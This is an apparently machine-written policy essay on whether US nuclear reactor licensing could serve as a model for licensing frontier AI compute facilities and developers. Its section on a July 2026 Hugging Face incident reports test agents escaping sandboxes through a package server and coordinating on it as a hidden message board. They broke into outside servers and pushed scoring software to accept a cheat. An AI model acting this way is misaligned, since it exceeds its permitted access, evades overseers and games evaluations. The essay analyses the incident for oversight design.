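# Nuclear Regulatory Commission reactor licensing as a model for licensing frontier compute facilities

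## Reactor licenses and why people propose them for AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without its approval, which carries conditions that bind the owner for as long as the plant runs. These conditions cover the reactor's operating limits, which equipment must work, what the owner may change without asking the NRC, and who may operate the controls.

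Since 2023 some legislators, AI executives and researchers have called for a similar license for the most powerful AI systems. One version would license the building where the computing happens. A frontier compute facility is a data center, or a linked group of them, large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. Like a power plant, it is expensive, hard to hide and fixed in one place, but it can be built in months, and most of the harm it could do would come from the software that runs there.

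### The agency and its legal test

Congress created the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and gave the AEC two jobs, encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, critics in the 1960s charged that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and siting were too weak, and by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. It split the AEC into the NRC, which regulates, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The NRC opened on January 19, 1975. An AI regulator told both to speed up the industry and to license it would face the same conflict between promotion and regulation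 as the AEC.

The 1954 Act lets the agency license a reactor only if the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress never defined the phrase. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency must positively find adequate protection before a reactor operates, but can let construction start on reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could run safely at the site. Lower courts then joined the two phrases, and "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" became the working test.

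A case summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter (1976) shows how much discretion the test leaves the agency. Excavation for two reactors had exposed an inactive geologic fault under a partly built plant. The agency's appeal board ruled that the design could stay as it was, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ruling. In principles published by the American Nuclear Society, NRC commissioner William Ostendorff concluded from the Act and the case law that the agency has wide discretion, that it may decide plant by plant, and that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, but that the matter must concern radiological hazards.

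The "adequate protection" standard is loose, but the detailed rules under it limit the commissioners' discretion. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from 2025, quotes a 1997 memorandum in which the Commission presumed that a plant meeting all NRC requirements gives adequate protection. If new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, that presumption can fail, and the NRC can impose further requirements. Congress could easily put the same phrase in an AI statute, but there is no comparable set of rules for AI, so for some years the standard would depend almost entirely on the regulator's judgment.

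### What an applicant has to show

An applicant makes its case in a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows that it stays safe in the accidents it must withstand. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the report covers the plant's design, detailed data on the site, a set of hypothetical accidents, and the features that would prevent those accidents or reduce their effects. NRC staff check the report against the regulations and write their own evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, then reviews the application separately.

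The hypothetical accidents include the design-basis accidents, which a plant must be able to survive without an unacceptable release of radioactivity. The textbook example is a sudden break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. The applicant assumes that the pipe breaks and a piece of safety equipment fails at the same moment, then calculates whether the remaining pumps still keep the fuel cool enough. The method dates from a time when engineers could not estimate how likely these failures were, so they assumed bad conditions and showed that the plant could withstand them. In 1956 the AEC told Congress that public safety depended on recognizing every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents improbable, and containing the release or keeping people away from it.

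A licensing review can miss ways a reactor might fail. On March 28, 1979, a series of small equipment failures at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core, although the plant had been built to withstand much more dramatic events. Afterwards the NRC paid far more attention to operator training and to severe accidents that start with minor failures.

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how often chains of failures would lead to serious accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that its backup generators all fail to start one time in 1,000, and that the crew then fails to restore power in time half the time. The frequency of that chain is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000025 a year, or once in 40,000 years. Analysts add up the frequencies of many such chains to get a total for the plant. No method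 for doing this for ordinary US reactors existed until the NRC published its *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975.

The Commission later adopted a benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Its staff added a target of at most a one-in-ten chance that the containment building fails after core damage. Together, the targets allow at most one accident with both core damage and containment failure per 100,000 years. But in 1990 the commissioners told their staff not to turn these figures into licensing requirements, because the uncertainties were too large. They also said that the quality of a plant's day-to-day operation was vital to safety but that nobody could put a comparable number on it.

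The AEC licensed reactors for about two decades without being able to estimate how likely an accident was, so the lack of good failure statistics for AI models does not by itself rule out licensing them. But a reactor core holds a known quantity of radioactive material, so engineers could assume a worst-case release and calculate the dose at the site fence. An AI model has no such inventory from which to calculate a worst case.

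Once the NRC grants a license, the plant has a licensing basis, meaning all the requirements and commitments that apply to that particular plant. It includes the regulations, the license conditions, the design described in the safety analysis report, and the owner's written commitments to the NRC. *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions*, from GAIN, a Department of Energy program that helps reactor developers, states that the plant's configuration, as recorded in the safety analysis report, is among the conditions of the license. The report therefore continues to bind the owner long after the NRC has approved it. Two reactors of similar design can have quite different licensing bases, and every later question about changes, repairs or new rules starts from the plant's own licensing basis.

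Applicants can choose among three routes, all in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Part 50, which dates from 1956, requires a construction permit and later an operating license. Part 52, from 1989, allows a combined license that covers both. Part 53, in force since April 29, 2026, is open to any type of reactor and gives risk calculations a larger role, according to the NRC's *Pre-application Process* page. NRC (2026) described Part 53 as the first new framework for reactor licensing since 1989. Executive Order 14300 also directs the agency to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Anyone who proposes "an NRC for AI" should therefore specify which version of the NRC's licensing rules they mean.

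### How the comparison reached AI

The idea gained attention in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the license. Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the precedent Altman cited at the hearing was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs around the world. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI and the A-bomb*, nonetheless describe him as having suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. Their paraphrase fits the licensing agency he proposed better than the precedent he cited.

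The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for AI legislation that September. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents, and the oversight body could audit it. The framework, an outline rather than a bill, would have licensed companies and their models, as Altman had proposed, with no separate license for data centers.

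Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whose work had included software for nuclear plants, took the comparison more literally than most of the people making it. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an October 2023 essay for *Time*, she argued that companies which compare the dangers of AI to nuclear ones should have to show, as nuclear engineers do, that a system is safe enough before anyone uses it. In a paper the same year for the security firm Trail of Bits, she set out what this would involve. Engineers first define a system's use and setting, because otherwise they cannot list what might go wrong. She used "alignment" to mean that a system does what its makers intend and "safety" to mean that it does not harm people, so a system could be aligned but unsafe.

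Her argument relies only on the engineering practice of stating hazards in advance and producing evidence that they have been addressed. Aviation and rail do the same, so a data center need not resemble a reactor for the argument to apply. The difficulty is that the practice assumes a defined use. A reactor makes heat, and its owner can describe every state in which it is allowed to do so, whereas companies sell general-purpose models for their wide range of uses.

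*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history or policy to make recommendations about AI. It sorts them by the problem they address: the early control of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group bears on licensing, and Hatz calls it relatively new.

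Several works in the domestic group treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as possible models. Their proposals tend to involve a single outside regulator with a clear mandate and its own technical experts, which would oversee a system through development, testing and release. Akash Wasil and colleagues recommend "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds, a requirement close to the one reactor applicants face. Under other proposals, private auditors would check a company's management and security while a public body evaluates the dangerous capabilities of its models. Trout draws on nuclear liability law, which channels claims to the plant's operator, caps them and requires insurance. Ortega studies incident reporting and advises developers to decide beforehand which events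 they must report.

Hatz finds this group "quite optimistic". That optimism is weak evidence that licensing would work, because nobody has yet tried any of these proposals. Her selection rules also admit only works that use a nuclear case to advise on AI, which leaves out people who simply dismiss the comparison. Hatz reports the domestic proposals as rules for developers and their models. Computing hardware comes up mainly in the international groups, where researchers compare chips with uranium because both are physical, scarce and made by few suppliers. A license for a frontier compute facility would combine the two ideas by applying the kind of safety review used for nuclear plants to the hardware.

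### Licensing power plants and controlling weapons

Much of the AI literature that draws nuclear analogies refers to arms control, which differs from reactor licensing. In reactor licensing, a company asks its own government for permission and offers evidence that its plant will not harm people nearby. The government can refuse, inspect, fine or shut the plant down. In arms control, governments bargain with one another. Inspectors from a body such as the IAEA, founded in 1957, check that nobody diverts material from power stations to bombs, but they cannot revoke a license.

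The best-known objections to the nuclear analogy are about arms control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) bases its argument on three differences. First, AI has uses across the economy, while fission matters in world politics mainly as a weapon. Second, governments can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent ingredient, since smugglers move chips and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, a single old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves.

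The last of these has little to do with licensing a building. The point about ingredients counts somewhat against licensing, but less than it counts against a treaty. The NRC can inspect a plant in Georgia without keeping uranium out of other countries' hands, and a US agency could inspect a US data center even if smugglers were supplying a rival abroad. Licensing would lose much of its value, though, if developers moved their largest training runs overseas, or if better algorithms let them match frontier results in facilities too small to need a license.

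AI's generality is also an objection to using power-plant licensing as a model. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and that nothing in the system separates the dangerous use from the others. They add that people can copy a released model without limit and cheaply remove its safeguards. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, doubts that the line between peaceful and military nuclear uses was ever so clear, since most proliferation crises centered on a dispute over where it lay, and governments had to negotiate it. She is right about treaties, but her point is less helpful to a licensing agency. The NRC's broad discretion works partly because every question it considers concerns radiation. An AI agency would have to choose which hazards to regulate before it could ask whether protection against them was adequate.

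None of this is an argument against prior approval itself. AI Frontiers recommends the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new drug can be sold, as one of the better models. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments consider requiring rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before companies release advanced systems. The disagreement is over what companies should need approval for, and whether it makes sense to require it at the data center.

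### The example campus

Reactor rules are easier to judge when applied to a specific facility. The example campus is a hypothetical frontier compute facility that draws 1 gigawatt of electricity, about as much as one large reactor produces. It has 500,000 accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that train and run AI models. Each accelerator uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The campus has ten halls, each with 50,000 accelerators drawing 100 megawatts.

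The first hall starts operating in month 6 of the project, while builders are still working on the other nine. Another opens each month until the last one opens in month 15. The owner replaces the chips every four years, an average of more than 10,000 chips a month.

The facility operator runs the campus, and the developer trains models there and decides how people may use them. Sometimes one company does both. The campus is hypothetical, and all its figures are round numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

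## What hazard the license covers and who must hold it

The drafters of a license for the example campus must decide what harm it should prevent and which company must prevent it. Both answers are nearly automatic for a reactor because the dangerous material and the company responsible for it are in the same place, but at a data center the hazard and the responsible company are often in different places.

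### Reactor hazards and compute hazards

A running reactor splits uranium atoms into radioactive fragments, which pose nearly all the danger to the public. They stay inside the fuel unless something damages it. Engineers can calculate how much of each substance the core holds from the reactor's power and how long the fuel has been in use. The amounts of the short-lived substances that matter most early in an accident are roughly proportional to power. So is the heat that the fragments give off after the reaction stops, which starts at about 6 or 7 percent of full power. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat still makes about 200 megawatts just after shutdown, and the plant has to carry that heat away.

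An AI license would cover the hazards posed by models, rather than the example campus's ordinary industrial hazards, such as diesel tanks and high-voltage equipment. Training could produce a dangerous model, someone could steal a model's weights or use the model to do harm, and a model could act outside its authority.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the closest equivalent to a reactor's radioactive inventory, because whoever copies them has the model. But a thief can copy them while leaving the originals in place. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

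The building is a sensible place to control part of this hazard, because its operator can guard the halls, vet technicians and cap the rate at which data leaves. At 100 megabits a second, the same copy would take about 22 hours, giving someone a chance to notice. However, a developer may keep copies in several data centers and let researchers reach them from elsewhere, so a thief can pick the least secure location. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that no AI company had yet reached even the third of the research institute RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop a criminal syndicate.

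Nuclear material can be moved, so nuclear law licenses its possession as well as reactors. A company generally needs a license to hold enriched uranium or plutonium even if it runs no reactor. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites a similar US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which requires most people who possess, use or transfer them to register, pass security checks and accept inspections. A drafter worried mainly about theft could likewise require a license for anyone who holds the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, at any site.

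Misuse is harder to control at the facility. The operator cannot easily tell a customer's exchange of text with a model about building a weapon from millions of harmless ones. The developer can train the model to refuse, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, or withhold the model from the public. The decision to publish the weights is the last good point of control, since nobody can recall the copies.

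An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps with little human input. It can do damage without a malicious user if it takes steps that nobody authorized. The developer decides what tools and passwords an agent gets and who monitors it. The facility's network can provide a second barrier, but only if someone tells the operator which machines need to be cut off from the internet.

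Unsafe training means a training run that gives a model a dangerous ability or an unintended tendency. Anderljung and colleagues treat this as a main reason to regulate, since such abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. The facility operator can measure a run's electricity use but cannot tell from it what the model can do. The developer chooses the data, tasks and rewards, and can pause to test a partly trained model.

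Of the four hazards, only theft gives a strong reason to license the building, and a building license would cover only some of the copies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws, and ran in isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents escaped through an internal server that supplied software packages, then searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test. Between July 11 and 13 they got into Hugging Face's production systems and ran code on 41 servers.

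OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, shows that the company had several chances to stop this. In May, agents in training runs were already leaving notes for one another on the package server, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI took it offline, removed the test machines' shared password, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7.

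By the next day, agents had found another way out. OpenAI did not detect the wider problem until July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in.

If the test machines had been in a licensed facility, the license could have required a network barrier between high-risk tests and the internet that did not depend on one package server. It could also have required the company to report any sandbox escape within a day and halt similar tests until a regulator approved a restart. The events of June 27 and July 5 would both have triggered this second requirement, which seems the most useful thing a license could have added. It might not have been enough, though, because the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. A regulator who relied on their account might have approved the restart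 too.

A license could also have settled who investigates. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a post of the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. The agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.

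OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June, which bear most directly on how the company was managing the risk. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehavior to its root causes, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A license could require the holder to keep the records and let investigators set their own scope.

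Rules about the building could not have addressed other causes. OpenAI found that during one training run the model increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of its tools, and that training then reinforced this behavior. It also found that agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Preventing this would have required the company to change how it trained the model and designed the test.

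A company renting out the hardware would probably have missed the entire episode, because most of the early traffic ran between a customer's own machines and server and would have looked like ordinary use. Tests like these also need far less hardware than a large training run, so a company could conduct them at a site too small to need a facility license. A license for releasing models would not have covered a model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

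### What the license could attach to

The incident is a good test for the four things a government could license.

| Licensed unit | Who applies | What the review covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Facility operator | Guards, network barriers, chips, power, customer records | Gives little information about what customers train, and misses small sites |
| Developer | The company that trains the models | Security, testing rules, monitoring and incident response at every site | A general approval may overlook one unusually risky model |
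| Training run | Developer, before each large run | Planned computation, expected abilities, security, points for testing | Misses small runs and most use after training |
| Model release | Developer, before sale or publication | Test results and safeguards for public use | Misses theft and internal use |

A reactor license permits a named company to run a named plant. The blogger aashishreddy argues that nuclear regulation targets licensed operators and that AI rules should likewise target companies, instead of artifacts such as a training run above some size. The advice is reasonable for AI, but the description of nuclear law is only partly right, because a company that is competent to run one reactor still needs approval for the next.

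Anderljung and colleagues propose a license to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. The deployment license, like a drug approval, would depend on the developer showing that the model meets set standards. The development license would require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They suggest a development license because thieves can take a model before release and because companies use models internally before deploying them. OpenAI's research model is a close example of the second reason. Anderljung and colleagues leave open whether the license should attach to the activity or to the company.

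In 2023 they were also cautious about timing, because they feared that early rules would become fixed while the science was still immature. They thought licensing suitable only for the highest-risk work, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. The July incident is some evidence on the first condition. Whether other kinds of regulation are inadequate is still unclear, because the United States has little experience with mandatory rules of any kind for frontier developers.

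*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most detailed procedure, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of aircraft. A developer would tell a new agency how much computation it planned to use. Above 10^26 operations, it would need an authorization before it started training. To apply, it would submit the model's design, a training schedule and estimates of what the model could do at intermediate points in training. During training, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to check each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and if the model passed, the agency would issue terms for deploying it.

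*Certified Safe* gives data centers only a side role, through a certificate based on the FAA's approval of aircraft factories. The main review covers the model itself, not any system built around it. That choice looks weaker after July 2026. OpenAI concluded that agents pooling their work through the message board could do far more than one agent alone, and it had switched off the safeguards it puts on public products. A reviewer testing one copy of the model in isolation could have missed both the added capability and the missing safeguards. *Certified Safe* does list secret internal deployment among the main enforcement problems.

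*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from campaigners who want to delay superintelligence, goes further toward licensing hardware. It proposes a compute license for operators of large concentrations of computing power and a separate license for training models. Of the four designs, it gives facility operators the clearest duty of their own, but developers would still need a license.

Belfield describes a system that a government could build in stages. Developers would first notify it of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting. Data centers would serve mainly to catch undeclared runs, by filing usage reports that auditors would check. Regulators could also block a model's release if independent tests did not show that it was safe enough. A company that refused oversight could lose permission to assemble chips in large numbers, which would give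 the government its leverage. Belfield expects such rules to apply to only five to ten companies worldwide.

A drafter could reasonably license both the developer and the facility operator. The developer would hold the main license, covering security, testing and internal use wherever its models run, and would need separate approval for its largest training runs. The facility operator would hold a narrower license covering what it controls. The drawback is that two companies, and possibly two sets of inspectors, would share responsibility, which matters most when the developer is a tenant.

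### When the operator rents out the halls

Suppose the facility operator of the example campus leases eight halls to one developer and rents the other two to hundreds of smaller customers. The operator controls the doors, the power and the outside network connections. It knows who pays and roughly how heavily the chips are used. It doesn't know which model the developer is training, what the developer's agents are allowed to do, or whether the developer's monitoring team has ignored an alert.

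Reactors rarely raise this problem. A household that buys electricity from a nuclear plant cannot change what happens in the core, but a tenant who rents a data hall decides almost everything that happens on the chips. Some reactors have one owner and another operator, and the NRC names both on the license. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the license covers Southern Nuclear, which runs the reactors, and the utilities that own them. But Southern Nuclear can take responsibility for the reactors, while a landlord cannot do the same for its tenant's software.

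If the operator held the only license, it would have to impose safety duties on the developer by contract and check that the developer met them. It would need engineers who understood model training, a right to inspect the developer's most valuable secrets, and the willingness to cut off a tenant that fills 80 percent of its campus. Most operators would struggle to do all this, and the regulator would end up supervising the operator when it should be supervising the developer.

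Separate licenses for the operator and the developer work better. Before turning on the eight halls, the operator would check that the developer had a valid license, much as a pharmacist checks for a prescription. The operator would also keep records of which customer used which chips, report any customer whose total use passed a set amount, and be able to disconnect a hall on the regulator's order. The developer would be responsible for the training and the agents, and would have to tell the operator which machines needed isolation. A company that is both operator and developer would hold both licenses, since it may also train on other companies' campuses.

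Customers could evade this by splitting orders among shell companies or buying through resellers. Belfield mentions one technical check, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work itself, which protects trade secrets but reveals very little about safety.

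On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole in US export rules through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A licensing law based only on who owned the chips would have the same loophole.

### Setting a size threshold

A reactor license sets the reactor's maximum heat output in megawatts. The operator calculates actual output from the flow and temperature of water through the plant. The radioactive inventory and the heat remaining after shutdown both grow with power, so the limit also bounds the accident that the plant must withstand. An owner needs NRC approval to raise the limit.

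A size threshold would mostly decide who has to apply for a compute facility license. Counting chips is simple, but it treats slow and fast chips alike unless the rule names the chip models it covers. Megawatts are easier to check because the utility meters them, but a power threshold would also cover large data centers that do no AI work. Operations per second come closest to what matters for training, although the figure depends on arithmetic precision and how well the chips work together. Existing AI rules and proposals mostly use the total operations in a training run. That total describes the model, so a regulator has to convert it before applying it to a facility.

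If each accelerator on the example campus did 10^15 useful training operations a second (an invented round figure), the whole campus would do 5 × 10^20 a second and reach the 10^26 operations of *Certified Safe* in about 56 hours. One hall would need 23 days. A developer willing to train for 100 days would need only about 11,600 accelerators, which draw 23 megawatts.

That is a small facility by current standards. Bills about data centers' power and pollution already use thresholds in this range. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* describes a Senate-passed bill on grid costs for sites that need more than 20 megawatts. A House bill on environmental reporting has a 50-megawatt threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). At the assumed chip speed, a site just under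 50 megawatts could finish a run of 10^26 operations in under seven weeks.

The right threshold also changes as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (weights) and that a model with 7 billion beat it on a widely used knowledge test by late 2023. Suppose, again with an invented rate, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, training a model that once took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many, and the 100-day version of the run would need less than 3 megawatts, so the threshold could fail even if nobody cheated.

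Lowering the threshold every year would add to the number of license applications, which would grow even under a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper and faster. *Certified Safe* warns that the agency could receive more applications than it can handle. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. That keeps the workload manageable but exempts models as capable as those that once needed a license. A drafter has to decide whether the license covers the most advanced models of the day or all models above a fixed level of danger, because one threshold cannot track both for long.

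Developers could also spread a training run over several sites. If the licensing threshold were 100 megawatts, twelve 85-megawatt sites would together match the example campus, and none would need a license. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, which is slower over long distances, but methods that need fewer exchanges make splitting a run more practical. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training, or large algorithmic gains, would make regulating through computing power much less attractive.

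Splitting a reactor into two plants of half the size makes each accident smaller, because each plant holds about half the radioactive material, and the plants can be in different states. Splitting a training run across sites still produces the same model, possibly with a copy of its weights at every site. The House bill on environmental reports at least covers a "connected group" of facilities as well as a single one. For AI hazards, it would be better to add up all the computation a developer uses for one model, wherever the chips are. The developer can report this total, and facility operators' records can help check it. The agency would also need power to require review of smaller projects, as *Certified Safe* allows for models with unusual designs or expected abilities.

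### What current law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish a safety framework, and developers must report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also puts its duties on large developers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce major risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure, belongs in this group.

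None of these laws requires a developer to get a license before training a model, and none puts the main duties on the data center. No jurisdiction appears to license compute facilities for the hazards of the AI models inside them. The October 2026 Common Dreams opinion essay *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that the United States has no licensing for frontier AI, no independent testing before deployment and no legal authority to stop a dangerous project. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters and large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

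Bills in Congress have treated data centers and frontier AI safety as separate subjects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists data-center bills about electricity, water and emissions, and separate frontier-safety bills aimed at developers. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. By late November another sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to expand the reporting duties, according to Lau and colleagues.

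The June version would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, so it could in principle have applied to the kind of testing that went wrong at OpenAI. But the Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", whereas the NRC can refuse a reactor license without such a finding.

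## Choosing the approval stages

A licensing system can require approval once in the life of a project or several times. The NRC has used both approaches, and during 2026 it was adding new routes. The routes all use roughly the same sequence of reviews, but they differ in how often an applicant goes through it and which questions the agency settles each time.

### The steps of an NRC review

Applicants usually show their plans to the NRC staff before filing anything, and the staff point out gaps and the questions they expect to take longest. These talks don't bind the agency, but they can produce methods that other companies reuse. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's July 2026 proposal to rewrite much of the licensing code, suggests that applicants could propose a general way of sorting a plant's parts by their importance to safety, which anyone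 could cite if the staff endorsed it. An AI licensing agency would depend on such talks even more, because at first neither side would know what a good application looked like.

When the application arrives, the staff check that it is complete enough to review. If it is, they docket it, which means they enter it in the agency's files and start the formal review. Docketing does not mean the staff have found the plant safe.

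Staff specialists then review the safety analysis report and send the applicant written questions. The burden of proof stays with the applicant. In January 2022 the NRC denied an application from Oklo, a reactor startup, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which equipment mattered to safety. It did so without finding that the reactor was dangerous. An AI licensing statute would also need to make denial the default when information is insufficient, or an applicant could gain by answering vaguely.

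Other staff review the project's environmental effects, as federal law requires before a major federal decision. In the *Calvert Cliffs* case of 1971, a federal appeals court held that the AEC could not leave environmental issues out of licensing hearings that covered safety and security. A federal license for data centers would probably fall under the same law. A review meant to prevent the theft of model weights could then turn into a dispute about water use and gas turbines, unless Congress wrote an exemption.

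The application also goes to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which Congress wrote into law in 1957 because of a dispute over a construction permit. In 1956 the committee had told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that there was too little information to show that Fermi 1, a novel reactor planned near Detroit, could run safely at its site. The AEC issued the permit anyway and kept the committee's letter from the public. The 1957 law required the committee to publish its reports.

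In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter about the July proposal, the ACRS supported the proposal overall but warned that making such broad changes so quickly could leave contradictions in the rules. It also found that the draft siting guidance did not make clear whether applicants had to consider a sudden power surge in a reactor that fails to shut down. In some microreactors (very small reactors, many designed for factory production), such a surge could do much more harm than a loss of cooling.

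A rule the NRC published on November 17, 2026, would limit the committee to reviews the agency believes the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the Commission would no longer have to send license renewals to the committee. The committee would also lose its power to recommend a new rule and get a response within 90 days. The change takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the reform would put the committee's expertise "where it matters most", according to the announcement reprinted in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

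Almost every application to an AI agency would be novel for the first few years, so a similar limit on subject matter would change little. Losing the committee's right to raise new subjects would matter more. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose the dates that outside investigators examined, and those dates left out the early warnings. A standing committee that can choose its own topics, and that the agency must answer, offers some protection against that.

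In the traditional order, the hearing comes next. The Atomic Energy Act requires one for a construction permit even when nobody objects. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) removed a list of environmental findings that the presiding official had to make, and lets the agency hold this hearing earlier in the review. A contested hearing happens only if someone with a stake in the project raises a specific dispute that the NRC accepts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) explains that, under a separate rule, contested hearings will start soon after the NRC accepts the dispute, rather than after the staff finishes its review, and will run to fixed deadlines.

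A reactor's neighbors have an obvious stake in it, but a stolen or misused model could harm people anywhere, so an AI statute would have to define who can object to a license. It would also need a way to hear evidence about security weaknesses in private.

After all this, the Commission, or staff acting for it, issues the license with conditions or refuses it.

### One approval or two

Under Part 50, an owner goes through most of these steps twice. It first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis report, when the design can still have gaps. The applicant must describe the main features, identify any safety features that still need research, and set out a program for that research. The NRC can issue the permit if it has reasonable assurance that the open safety questions will be resolved before construction ends. When the plant is nearly complete, the owner submits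 a final report and needs a separate operating license.

Fermi 1 was licensed this way. Labor unions challenged its permit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once an owner had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would favor the owner over the public. The reactor later got permission to operate. In October 1966 a piece of metal came loose inside it and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, but two rounds of review had not prevented the accident.

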